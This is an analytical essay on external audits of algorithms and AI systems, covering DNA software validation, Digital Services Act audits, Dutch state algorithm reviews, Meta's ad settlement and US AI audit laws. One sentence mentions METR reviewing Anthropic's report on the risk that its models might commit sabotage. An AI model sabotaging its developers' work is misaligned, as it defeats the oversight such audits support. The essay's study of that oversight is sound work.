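A published standard can also be too vague for anyone to fail. US crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. A laboratory has to test the software before using it, and in 2020 the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published a standard for these tests, ASB 018.

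*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (April 2026) examined five such audits, totaling more than 280 pages, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. It found that all five could be read as complying with the standard but fell short of its aims.

The standard defines validation as checking software against "predetermined specifications" but does not require laboratories to write any down. It asks them only to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. In the Maryland laboratory's tests, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not said what it expected. None of the five reports called any observed error unacceptable, and the New York reports described false positives as something other than a software failure.

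Sample sizes also varied widely, because the standard calls only for "sufficient" studies. New York tested 169 two-person mixtures of DNA in its 2021 audit, and Maryland tested 30. Maryland used a single four-person sample to measure how much the results varied between runs.

The Florida and Maryland audits also left out the hardest part of the job, which is estimating how many people contributed to a sample. Analysts have to enter this number into the software, and in New York's 2021 audit they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some of these errors led the software to miss true contributors. The Florida and Maryland laboratories instead entered the correct number, which no analyst has in a real case. The standard allowed this. It requires laboratories to address accuracy and, in a separate clause, to evaluate users' inputs, but it doesn't require them to measure how the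 inputs affect accuracy.

Courts rely on these audits. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results. Other federal courts have excluded results because the sample fell outside the laboratory's validated range. That safeguard works only if an audit sets limits, but none of the five audits used the errors it found to restrict the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse.

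The researchers deliberately read each requirement as loosely as its wording allowed, so their result shows what the standard permits. A strict accreditor might have rejected some of the audits. Only Maryland had claimed compliance, and three of the audits predate the standard. The researchers take this as a sign that the standard required laboratories to change very little. Five reports are also a small sample, since the maker of the STRmix software says that 91 US laboratories use it. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software.

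They recommend that standards specify who does what, the least that counts as doing it, and any preliminary step that other requirements depend on. They would also bring in people other than the standard's users, particularly defence lawyers, since laboratories will tend to ask for flexibility. A clause written this way might read:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall list the types of sample it intends to analyse and state the highest false-positive rate it will accept for each. The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors. The laboratory shall not use the software on any type of sample whose measured rate exceeds the stated maximum.

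The standard could let each laboratory choose its own rate, but require it to put that rate in writing. A laboratory could still choose a lax rate, but a defence lawyer could then challenge it.

### Benchmarks that platforms set for themselves

The largest online platforms already choose their own benchmarks for some of their duties under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess their compliance. The European Commission's rules for these audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), require the platform to first give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information.

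Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reviews most of the reports that 19 companies published at the end of 2024. Facebook's report shows how the platform interprets the Digital Services Act. The Act requires "timely" handling of users' complaints about moderation decisions, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook sets the threshold at seven infringements in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel calls this benchmark surprisingly friendly to offenders.

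There is a reasonable case for starting from the platform's figures. The Act is new and loosely worded, so someone has to propose a number, and the platform knows its own operations. A published number gives critics and regulators something definite to dispute. If each auditor interpreted the law independently, similar platforms could get different results for the same conduct, and Holznagel accepts that audits might become more subjective.

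Holznagel objects that the auditor ends up measuring compliance with the company's reading of the law instead of with the law. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook, copied the text of the Act into its report as the audit criteria and added any definitions management had provided. Its contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel could not find one instance where it called a definition inadequate. The Act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram do not preserve a user's choice of that feed. The auditor raised no problem, apparently because it had never worked out what a genuine choice would require.

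Holznagel argues that "on the basis of" can only mean using compatible metrics, and that the auditor must still interpret the law. The recitals, in which the European Commission explains its rules, only partly support him. The Commission says there that the auditor should draw up the methods without influence from the platform, and it expects some duties to need the auditor's own interpretation in context. But if an auditor finds a platform compliant by the platform's own benchmarks and has doubts about those benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A platform could apparently set itself an easy target, meet it and receive a positive conclusion, although nothing in the rules excuses the auditor from commenting on the target.

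FTI Consulting, which audited X, did more than Ernst & Young. It applied specific readability tests to check whether the platform's terms and conditions were in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, and it disclosed the benchmark. This gave a vague duty a metric and a threshold. FTI also found many more compliance problems than the other auditors did, though Holznagel allows that X may comply less than other platforms.

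The regulation also requires the auditor to set a "materiality threshold", in words or figures, before starting. Deviations beyond this threshold would affect the auditor's conclusion, so it partly serves as a decision rule. If a platform handles 97% of complaints within its 72-hour deadline, the threshold determines whether the other 3% affect the conclusion.

The auditor may also draw on audit reports from similar services when assessing where the risks lie. If one social network handles complaints within 24 hours and another allows 72, the auditor can fairly ask the second why. Some duties have no figure to compare. The Act requires platforms to act "without undue delay" on notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with recognised expertise in spotting illegal content. Facebook had not defined the phrase. In such cases the auditor has to propose a limit or report that the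 platform's speed could not be tested.

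## Deciding whether outside review is feasible

An auditor who cannot test whether a platform meets one of its duties can report that and audit the rest. Sometimes so much of what the auditor needs is missing that it is better to postpone the review or choose another kind of reviewer. Whoever commissions the review can usually tell in advance whether this is the case by checking five conditions.

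| Condition | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed criteria | Nobody has set a metric and threshold | Two firms bidding for the work propose different tests |
| Qualified reviewers | The candidates know auditing but not the system, or the reverse | No bidder can show comparable work |
| Money and time | The budget covers reading documents but not checking records | The sample shrinks during the audit, or the vendor replaces the model before the report is out |
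| Legal permission | A licence forbids testing, or privacy law stops the employer from sharing records | The auditor receives summaries instead of records |
| Someone obliged to act | The findings go to a manager who is free to ignore them | The same problem appears in next year's report |

It makes sense to check the last condition first, because checking takes almost no effort and the money spent on a review is wasted if that condition isn't met. In February 2026, Dutch justice ministry inspectors reported errors in the software that the probation service used to assess whether prisoners were likely to reoffend. Researchers had warned about the software in 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Nobody was required to respond to their warning, even though it may have been sound.

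Some failures are easy to repair. An employer whose licence forbids testing can ask for audit rights when the contract comes up for renewal. If no single firm has all the skills needed, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several firms form a consortium or that one subcontract part of the work. Missing criteria are harder to repair, because a reviewer who starts without criteria will end up writing them.

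Cost depends mostly on how much the auditor checks personally. For the invented employer's hiring tool, suppose the auditor needs 10 days to agree the scope, 15 to obtain and count the application records, 10 to interview recruiters and 10 to write the report. At $1,500 a day, the audit would cost $67,500. An auditor who accepts the employer's own spreadsheet saves most of the 15 days, so a low bid may mean a weaker audit. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, enough for only a few days of such work.

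### A state auditor: nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. When it began reviewing algorithms, the government had no list of basic requirements to test them against, so the Court drew one up in consultation with many public bodies. The requirements fall under five themes: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management and ethics. The Court tried the list on three algorithms, and *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reports that the algorithms the Court examined could be analysed and were not black boxes.

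The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers nine algorithms in use at the time, each from a different organisation. The auditors looked for algorithms with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and for a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex systems. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

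| What the algorithm does | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Central Judicial Collection Agency | Met all requirements |
| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Driver testing office | Met all requirements |
| Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Met all requirements |
| Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Weak IT controls |
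| Awards housing benefit | Tax and Customs Administration | Weak IT controls |
| Assesses state pension applications | Social Insurance Bank | Weak IT controls |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | Could not verify the results itself; no assessment of the effects on data protection |
| Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Directorate-General for Migration | Outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what |
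| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Police | No check for bias |

The identity office had also outsourced its algorithm without settling who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An experienced IT auditor could find that without special knowledge of machine learning, which suggests that a shortage of AI specialists need not delay an entire review.

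The results went to both houses of parliament, and the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the faults. The police and the migration service were less willing to address them. The Netherlands Court of Audit called their responses "particularly worrying" and urged the responsible minister to step in (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police have since stopped using the crime forecasts, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024), though the audit may not have been the reason.

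The Court was also wary of simply switching off faulty systems. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

This route can cover only a small share of systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of them, and the Court saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk. The Court examines three algorithms in its yearly audit, according to a letter from the state secretary to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Szabó, 2025). At that rate, reviewing the systems in the 2024 count would take almost 90 years, even leaving out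 the 167 that were still experimental. The Court can choose the riskiest systems and hope that the prospect of an audit improves the others, but it cannot be a government's only check.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) can examine one system closely. Its 2026 report on the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, covers the iTrechter ("iFunnel"), which the police use to analyse data from roadside cameras. The cameras scan the number plate of every passing car, the software compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour, and officers decide which hits to follow up. The auditors tested the system against 48 risks and followed how one team that works on main roads used it.

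They found that the police controlled most of the risks wholly or partly. Several police departments consider whether each new profile is lawful and suitable, a public prosecutor has to approve it, and it expires within a year. But the police had never carried out the privacy impact assessment that the law requires for such large-scale processing, and their procedure for new profiles did not cover indirect discrimination. The team also did not track what its hits led to, so nobody could tell how many hits officers had acted on or how often they had been right to do so. The software was out of date, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

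The Netherlands Court of Audit leaves it to ministers to carry out its recommendations and tracks what they do in a Progress Monitor, which had six editions between 2014 and 2023 (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2025). It can also formally object to a ministry's management under the law on public accounts. Most auditors have fewer powers, but even with these, an agency determined to delay can take years to respond.

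### A reviewer under a settlement: Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, alleging that the algorithms that determined which users saw a housing advertisement relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Meta settled within days, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, stopped offering one of its advertising tools for housing, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to make the audience for each advertisement more representative.

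The settlement left the numbers for later, and the two sides agreed on them in January 2023. The *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* (2023) informed the court of this agreement, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026. The metric compares the users who were eligible to see an advertisement with those who actually saw it. If women make up 50% of the eligible users but 42% of the actual audience, the variance by sex is 8%. For more than two groups, the variance is calculated as the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to shift to match the other. The targets concern "coverage", the share of advertisements whose variance stays within a limit.

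Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth of its reports, covers May to August 2024. These were the results for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, which make up the vast majority:

| Measure | Target | Meta reported | Guidehouse calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
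| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

Four more targets applied when advertisements shown at least 300 times were counted. Meta met all eight, and Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's each time.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears because Guidehouse calculated its results from totals Meta supplied. Data on individual users was not available. To test Meta's method at an earlier stage, Guidehouse created an artificial dataset representing ten days of advertising and ran it through the same steps. This test can reveal a faulty formula, but not whether Meta's real totals were right.

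Race was a further difficulty because Meta does not store it. The company estimates it from surnames and postal areas, and counts a user as a member of a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. Guidehouse found that changing this threshold changed the results in the made-up data, but accepted 50% because researchers and regulators commonly use it. That is a reasonable defence, but the race figures still depend partly on the choice of threshold.

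Guidehouse handled the smaller faults well. For example, some samples of eligible users were smaller than Meta had requested, which could have inflated coverage. Guidehouse calculated the largest effect this could have had and compared it with the margin by which Meta had beaten each target. The effect was smaller than the margin every time, and the narrowest margin was 3.4 percentage points. An auditor can use the same approach whenever an error is hard to correct but its largest possible effect can be calculated.

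Each of the five conditions held here, at least formally. Both sides had agreed on the criteria, and the settlement gave the reviewer a legal role. Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement* quotes the Justice Department as saying that the court had the final say in disputes about what information Meta must provide. Even so, the first verification report came out a year after the settlement. The criteria were also a compromise that allowed almost a fifth of the larger advertisements to have a racial variance above 10%. By passing, Meta showed that it had met its agreement with the government, but individual housing advertisements may still have reached skewed audiences.

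### What current law asks for

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

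From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor's report must explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have the audit done. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, the penalty for a first violation alone gives the company little reason to pay for one.

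The criteria resemble those used in platform audits under the Digital Services Act. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that auditors there confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that publishes a vague framework will therefore get a favourable audit more easily than one that commits to specific figures.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the law as a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems and models. A state agency must convene working groups to write the organizations' standards and procedures, while a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors. Virginia is at an earlier stage. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party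 audits*, its legislators have asked a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on self-assessment. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and access to public benefits, the provider checks its own system against the Act, draws up the documentation and signs a declaration of conformity, with no outside review required. The main exception is remote biometric identification and similar systems, which must be assessed by a "notified body", an organisation designated by a member state, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body.

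These duties begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for regulated products. Vendors of hiring tools will award the CE mark to their own products, so an employer that wants an independent opinion will have to commission one.

### Are mandates premature?

Opponents of compulsory audits, including the California Chamber of Commerce, say such audits are premature while there are no standards and no profession to apply them. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, made the same complaint about Illinois's law, saying it describes a profession that does not exist. New York's legislators passed a similar audit requirement for frontier developers but dropped it after negotiations in which NYU Stern saw heavy industry influence.

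Much of the evidence about frontier AI supports the opponents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators could use only the public interface available to ordinary customers. Companies took part voluntarily and often updated their models without giving evaluators a chance to reassess them.

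Supporters reply that demand will produce both the auditors and the standards, as they say it did in finance. The Transparency Coalition, which testified for the California bills, argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they sign, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois has left about a year and a half to build the expertise.

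The history of accounting supports them less than they suggest. New York was licensing public accountants by 1896, but federal law didn't require audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public until the 1930s. The mandate therefore gave much more work to a profession that already existed.

Two recent mandates suggest that auditors appear quickly when a law requires them. Within about 16 months of New York City's hiring law taking effect, 11 auditors were working under it, and platforms also found auditors for the first round of reports under the Digital Services Act. Good standards take longer to develop. BABL AI's competitors did not have to adopt its detailed criteria for hiring audits, and Facebook's auditor accepted the platform's own definitions.

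The number of audits needed also differs between New York City and Illinois. In New York City, thousands of employers might need a hiring audit, so cheap and repeatable methods matter a great deal. Very few companies train models on the scale that Illinois specifies, so a handful of competent audit teams might be enough there. But each team would need people who understand frontier models, and the law requires "demonstrated competence" even though there is still no recognised qualification for this work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements.

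Their wider proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, offers a way to start before the hard problems are solved. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material and examines risks across the company. At the fourth and highest, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. They cite a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, as one of the first examples of a first-level audit. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

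Under one proposal, private firms would do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and because its proponents think it unwise to give one institution so much power over AI. Governments would set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. To increase demand for audits without relying only on mandates, public agencies would require them when buying AI, and insurers would offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Product safety provides a precedent, since manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for certification because customers may avoid goods without it.

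The objection that mandates are premature seems right for audits of whether a frontier model is safe, but much weaker for audits of whether the company did what it promised. An auditor can already check whether the developer ran the tests listed in its framework, limited access to the model's weights and recorded who approved a release. Six of the nine Dutch algorithms failed similar checks. Starting with these checks in 2028 is better than waiting for a complete science of model evaluation, provided that nobody presents the result as proof of safety. That condition will be difficult to meet. Financial auditors have long worked under what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although the auditor has promised less.

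### Choosing a route

A commissioned audit firm suits an auditee that wants the review, because one contract can settle the criteria, access and deadline. Hiring a firm does little to make the auditee act on the findings, unless the auditee has promised a regulator or its customers that it will.

A regulator can inspect without being invited, but it needs staff who can recognise a problem, as the weak enforcement of New York City's hiring law showed. When no regulator is interested, outsiders can start a review themselves. In 2021 Amnesty reported on the model that Dutch tax authorities had used to select childcare-benefit claims for investigation. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), Amnesty said the authorities' lack of transparency had left parents who suffered discrimination with no effective remedy. Outsiders can raise matters that the auditee would never have put in a contract, but they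 often have only the documents and testimony they can obtain. They may also face legal threats, so Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbours" for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice.

Internal peer review, in which colleagues who did not build the system examine it, is the quickest option and needs the least negotiation. The Dutch police and prosecutors caught many risks this way before a profile went into use, but only an outside auditor reported that the compulsory privacy assessment was missing. Companies can also review each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done by assessing the safety of each other's models. This brings in reviewers from outside the company, but both firms have an interest in how the public sees their industry.

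| Situation | Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer wants to check a tool and can agree criteria with the vendor | Commissioned audit firm | A fixed scope, access and deadline | The employer can ignore the findings |
| A government uses many algorithms, and ministers answer to parliament | State auditor | Legal authority and public follow-up | Reaches only a few systems a year |
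| There are signs of a breach, and the auditee will not cooperate | Regulator's inspection | No need for consent, and often the power to penalise | Depends on skilled staff |
| A lawsuit has established what the company must change | Reviewer appointed under a settlement | Agreed figures, with a court behind them | Covers only those figures, and ends with the settlement |
| Nobody with authority will look, or the harm is not yet understood | Uninvited outside researchers | Freedom to choose the question and publish | Limited access, and nobody has to respond |
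| The system changes every week, or the criteria are still unsettled | Internal peer review | Speed, low cost and full access | The public has only the organisation's word for the result |

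## Making the reviewer independent

In most of the audits described so far, the organisation under review chose and paid the auditor. An auditor can still do honest work, but a client that dislikes the result can hire another firm the next year. Suppose the invented employer pays $67,500 for its yearly audit and normally keeps an auditor for five years. An auditor that fails the tool in the first year risks losing the other four fees, a total of $270,000.

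Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, gathered evidence about this pressure from older kinds of audit, such as those of company accounts, pollution and car emissions. They argue that a supposedly third-party audit may work just like a self-assessment if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little afterwards.

### How an auditee can influence its auditor

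The simplest way for an auditee to influence an audit is to choose a lenient auditor. Car owners who can pick their own inspector tend to do this, and are less likely to return to a testing station that fails their car. A regulator can respond by accrediting auditors. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every scheme they surveyed where the auditee selects and pays a third-party auditor. Accreditation keeps out incompetent firms, but the auditee can still pick the most lenient accredited firm.

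Even if a law bans fees that depend on the result, auditors paid by the firms they audit have a reason to please them, because they hope to be hired again. Paying auditors from a common fund removes more of this pressure. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund than when the firms they audited paid them. Someone has to run the fund and set the fee, and auditors will do shallow work if the fee is too low.

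The auditor may also want to sell the client other services. Emissions-testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who had signalled that they might buy other services later. However, a study of expert reports for takeover targets found no effect on quality. Lawmakers usually respond by banning other services for a fixed period. But the prospect of future sales influenced the financial auditors, and auditors under a one-year ban can still hope to sell services after it expires.

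Auditors who hope for a job with the company they audit may be lenient with it. A cooling-off period before they can work there addresses this, but it deters specialists, who are scarce and often move between auditing firms and the companies they audit. Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors brings in a new perspective, but a new auditor may need months to understand a large platform's data, and the research on whether rotation improves audits is mixed.

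An auditee that controls the scope of an audit can shape the result without influencing the auditor's judgement. In the pymetrics audit, the researchers let the company help frame the questions, an arrangement they called a "cooperative audit". A law can fix the scope instead, or require the auditee to publish the contract, though publication helps only if somebody notices what the contract leaves out.

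Finally, the auditee may be able to edit the report or keep it private, as HireVue and some New York employers did. Auditees do have legitimate reasons to see a draft, because auditors get facts wrong and reports can contain trade secrets. A contract can allow for that without giving the auditee control:

> The employer may point out factual errors and confidential information within ten working days of receiving the draft. The auditor will decide whether to make each change and will list all requested changes in an appendix. The employer will pay the full fee before it sees the draft. The auditor will send the final report to the regulator, whatever its conclusions.

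An employer can refuse to sign this and look for an auditor who doesn't ask for it, so some of these safeguards have to come from the law.

### Three sets of rules

New York City, the EU and California each define an independent auditor, and they cover different routes of influence.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The employer or vendor chooses | The platform chooses and checks the auditor's independence itself | Not covered |
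| Fees that depend on the result | Not covered explicitly | Banned | Not covered explicitly |
| Other business | The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool | No related services for 12 months before and after the audit | The auditor must not review its own work |
| Jobs | No employment by the employer or vendor during the audit | Not covered explicitly | No seeking or accepting a job during the audit |
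| Long relationships | Not covered | Ten consecutive years at most | Not covered |
| Report | The employer publishes a summary | The platform must not interfere, and it publishes the report | The auditor gives the report to the auditee |

New York City's definition, the shortest, requires an auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement and to have no direct or material indirect financial interest in the employer or vendor during the audit. This would exclude a vendor's engineers and shareholders, but not obviously a consultancy that earns most of its income from unrelated work for the employer.

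Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, goes further on fees, other services and rotation. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, the other services include building or maintaining relevant software, training, subcontracted content moderation, and private checks of whether the platform complies with the Act. Auditing the company's accounts does not count, so a large accounting firm can hold both contracts, and the financial audit may be worth far more to the firm. The ten-year rotation limit cannot affect anyone until the 2030s, because the first audits date from 2024.

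The European Commission's (2024) regulation is strongest on interference. A platform cannot influence the choice of samples or the conclusions. The auditor must attach the contract and any engagement letters to the report, so readers can look for exclusions like the one on legal interpretation in Ernst & Young's contract with Facebook. Each audit must also check whether the previous year's audit met the rules. If the same firm carried out both, it must explain how it stayed objective about its own work. Nearly every platform kept its auditor for the second round, so this requirement usually applies.

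AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts such an audit must first register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from having any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence, but allows reasonable pay for the audit. That general clause might cover a success fee, but someone would have to argue that it does.

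Before passing the bill, legislators weakened its rules on auditors' employment. An earlier draft barred auditors from auditing any organisation that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from working for an auditee for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted law, the people conducting an audit cannot seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit, but they can accept an offer the day after they finish. The law keeps part of the rule on past employment by barring a firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the auditee in the matter under audit.

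The law has some useful provisions that the other two lack. The auditor must disclose gaps in the evidence or access it received, keep its supporting documents for ten years, and not punish employees who report misconduct to the authorities. Licensed accountants are treated as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, so AB 1405's strictness for accounting firms depends largely on those standards. Registration is not a mark of quality, and the state must publish a statement saying so. A vendor that wants an audit only for its marketing may not need a registered auditor.

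### X changes its auditor

The Digital Services Act has the most detailed of these rules, and X's case tests them. Albert follows the case through two rounds of audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an article for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam.

In December 2023 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly because it suspected X had breached its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. FTI Consulting was therefore auditing a platform already under investigation for some of the same duties.

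Most auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. Ernst & Young, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and all three belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. The group advises auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on such duties, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received no conclusions on their risk duties because of these investigations.

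FTI gave its conclusions anyway, and was the only auditor in the first round to find a platform non-compliant with the risk duties. FTI concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the risks from data separately, but never gave FTI that assessment. X had also counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but limits how far they spread, only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk.

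X refused to carry out the recommendations on these duties. It argued that the investigation was still open, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the scope as "all applicable and auditable obligations". BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating, so its audit did not establish whether X had fixed the problems FTI found.

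This looks like auditor shopping, in which a client drops a critical auditor for one it expects to be easier. X could have predicted that BDO would withhold those conclusions, because the group had already set out its position in a paper. But the order of events does not prove X's motive. X may have wanted a lower price, or FTI may not have wanted to continue. Some EU rules for other kinds of audit also require companies to change auditors periodically. BDO was following ordinary industry practice, and X would probably have got the same result from Ernst & Young, Deloitte or KPMG.

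The case doesn't show that auditor shopping is common either. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Pornhub has kept FTI despite bad results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The low number of changes is only mildly reassuring, because platforms with lenient auditors have no reason to leave them. X had the strongest reason to leave, and neither Article 37 nor the delegated regulation required it to explain why it did.

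X changed auditors, but the Commission still fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. The decision (European Commission, 2026) includes a section on X's argument about "the conclusions of the independent audit", which X had raised in defence of its advertising repository. A platform may therefore try to defend itself with an audit, though this did not work for X. In July 2026, the EU accepted X's plan to fix the violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X promised a better advertising repository and easier access to public data for researchers, and the European Commission says an independent external audit will assess the changes.

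The fine did not settle whether X had breached the risk duties, on which FTI's findings were harshest. In December 2026 X was still under investigation over sexually explicit images made with Grok, its AI chatbot.

### Appointment and payment by someone else

All three laws leave the choice of auditor to the auditee. Raji and colleagues think that having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay, would bring significant benefits. They also propose an oversight board for algorithm auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. The board would define the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who broke the rules. It could also require rotation and stop auditors from selling other services to their clients. There is some evidence that such supervision works. Financial auditors whom the US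 board was allowed to inspect did better work than those it was not, most of whom audited foreign companies.

Raji and colleagues would also let outsiders influence which systems get audited. They suggest a national database where people could report harm from an algorithm, like the one US regulators keep for side effects of drugs. A regulator could then invite bids or offer bounties for audits of systems that attract repeated complaints. This would help with harms the auditee doesn't want to investigate. But the complaints would be skewed, because people in poorer neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city services, and applicants may not know that an algorithm rejected them. Raji and colleagues therefore want regulators to correct for differences in reporting and to seek out minority groups' views.

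New York City could appoint auditors itself. Each employer with a covered tool would pay the city a fixed fee, and the city would draw an auditor at random from those without a conflict of interest. The employer could not dismiss the auditor. A second auditor would repeat one audit in ten, because an auditor on a fixed fee can earn more by hurrying.

The proposal has weaknesses. A randomly chosen auditor may know nothing about the tool, and the city's enforcement record gives little reason to expect it to run the scheme well. When a government agency is audited, an auditor appointed by the same government may not be independent. In that case, a state auditor that answers to parliament, as in the Netherlands, is a better choice.

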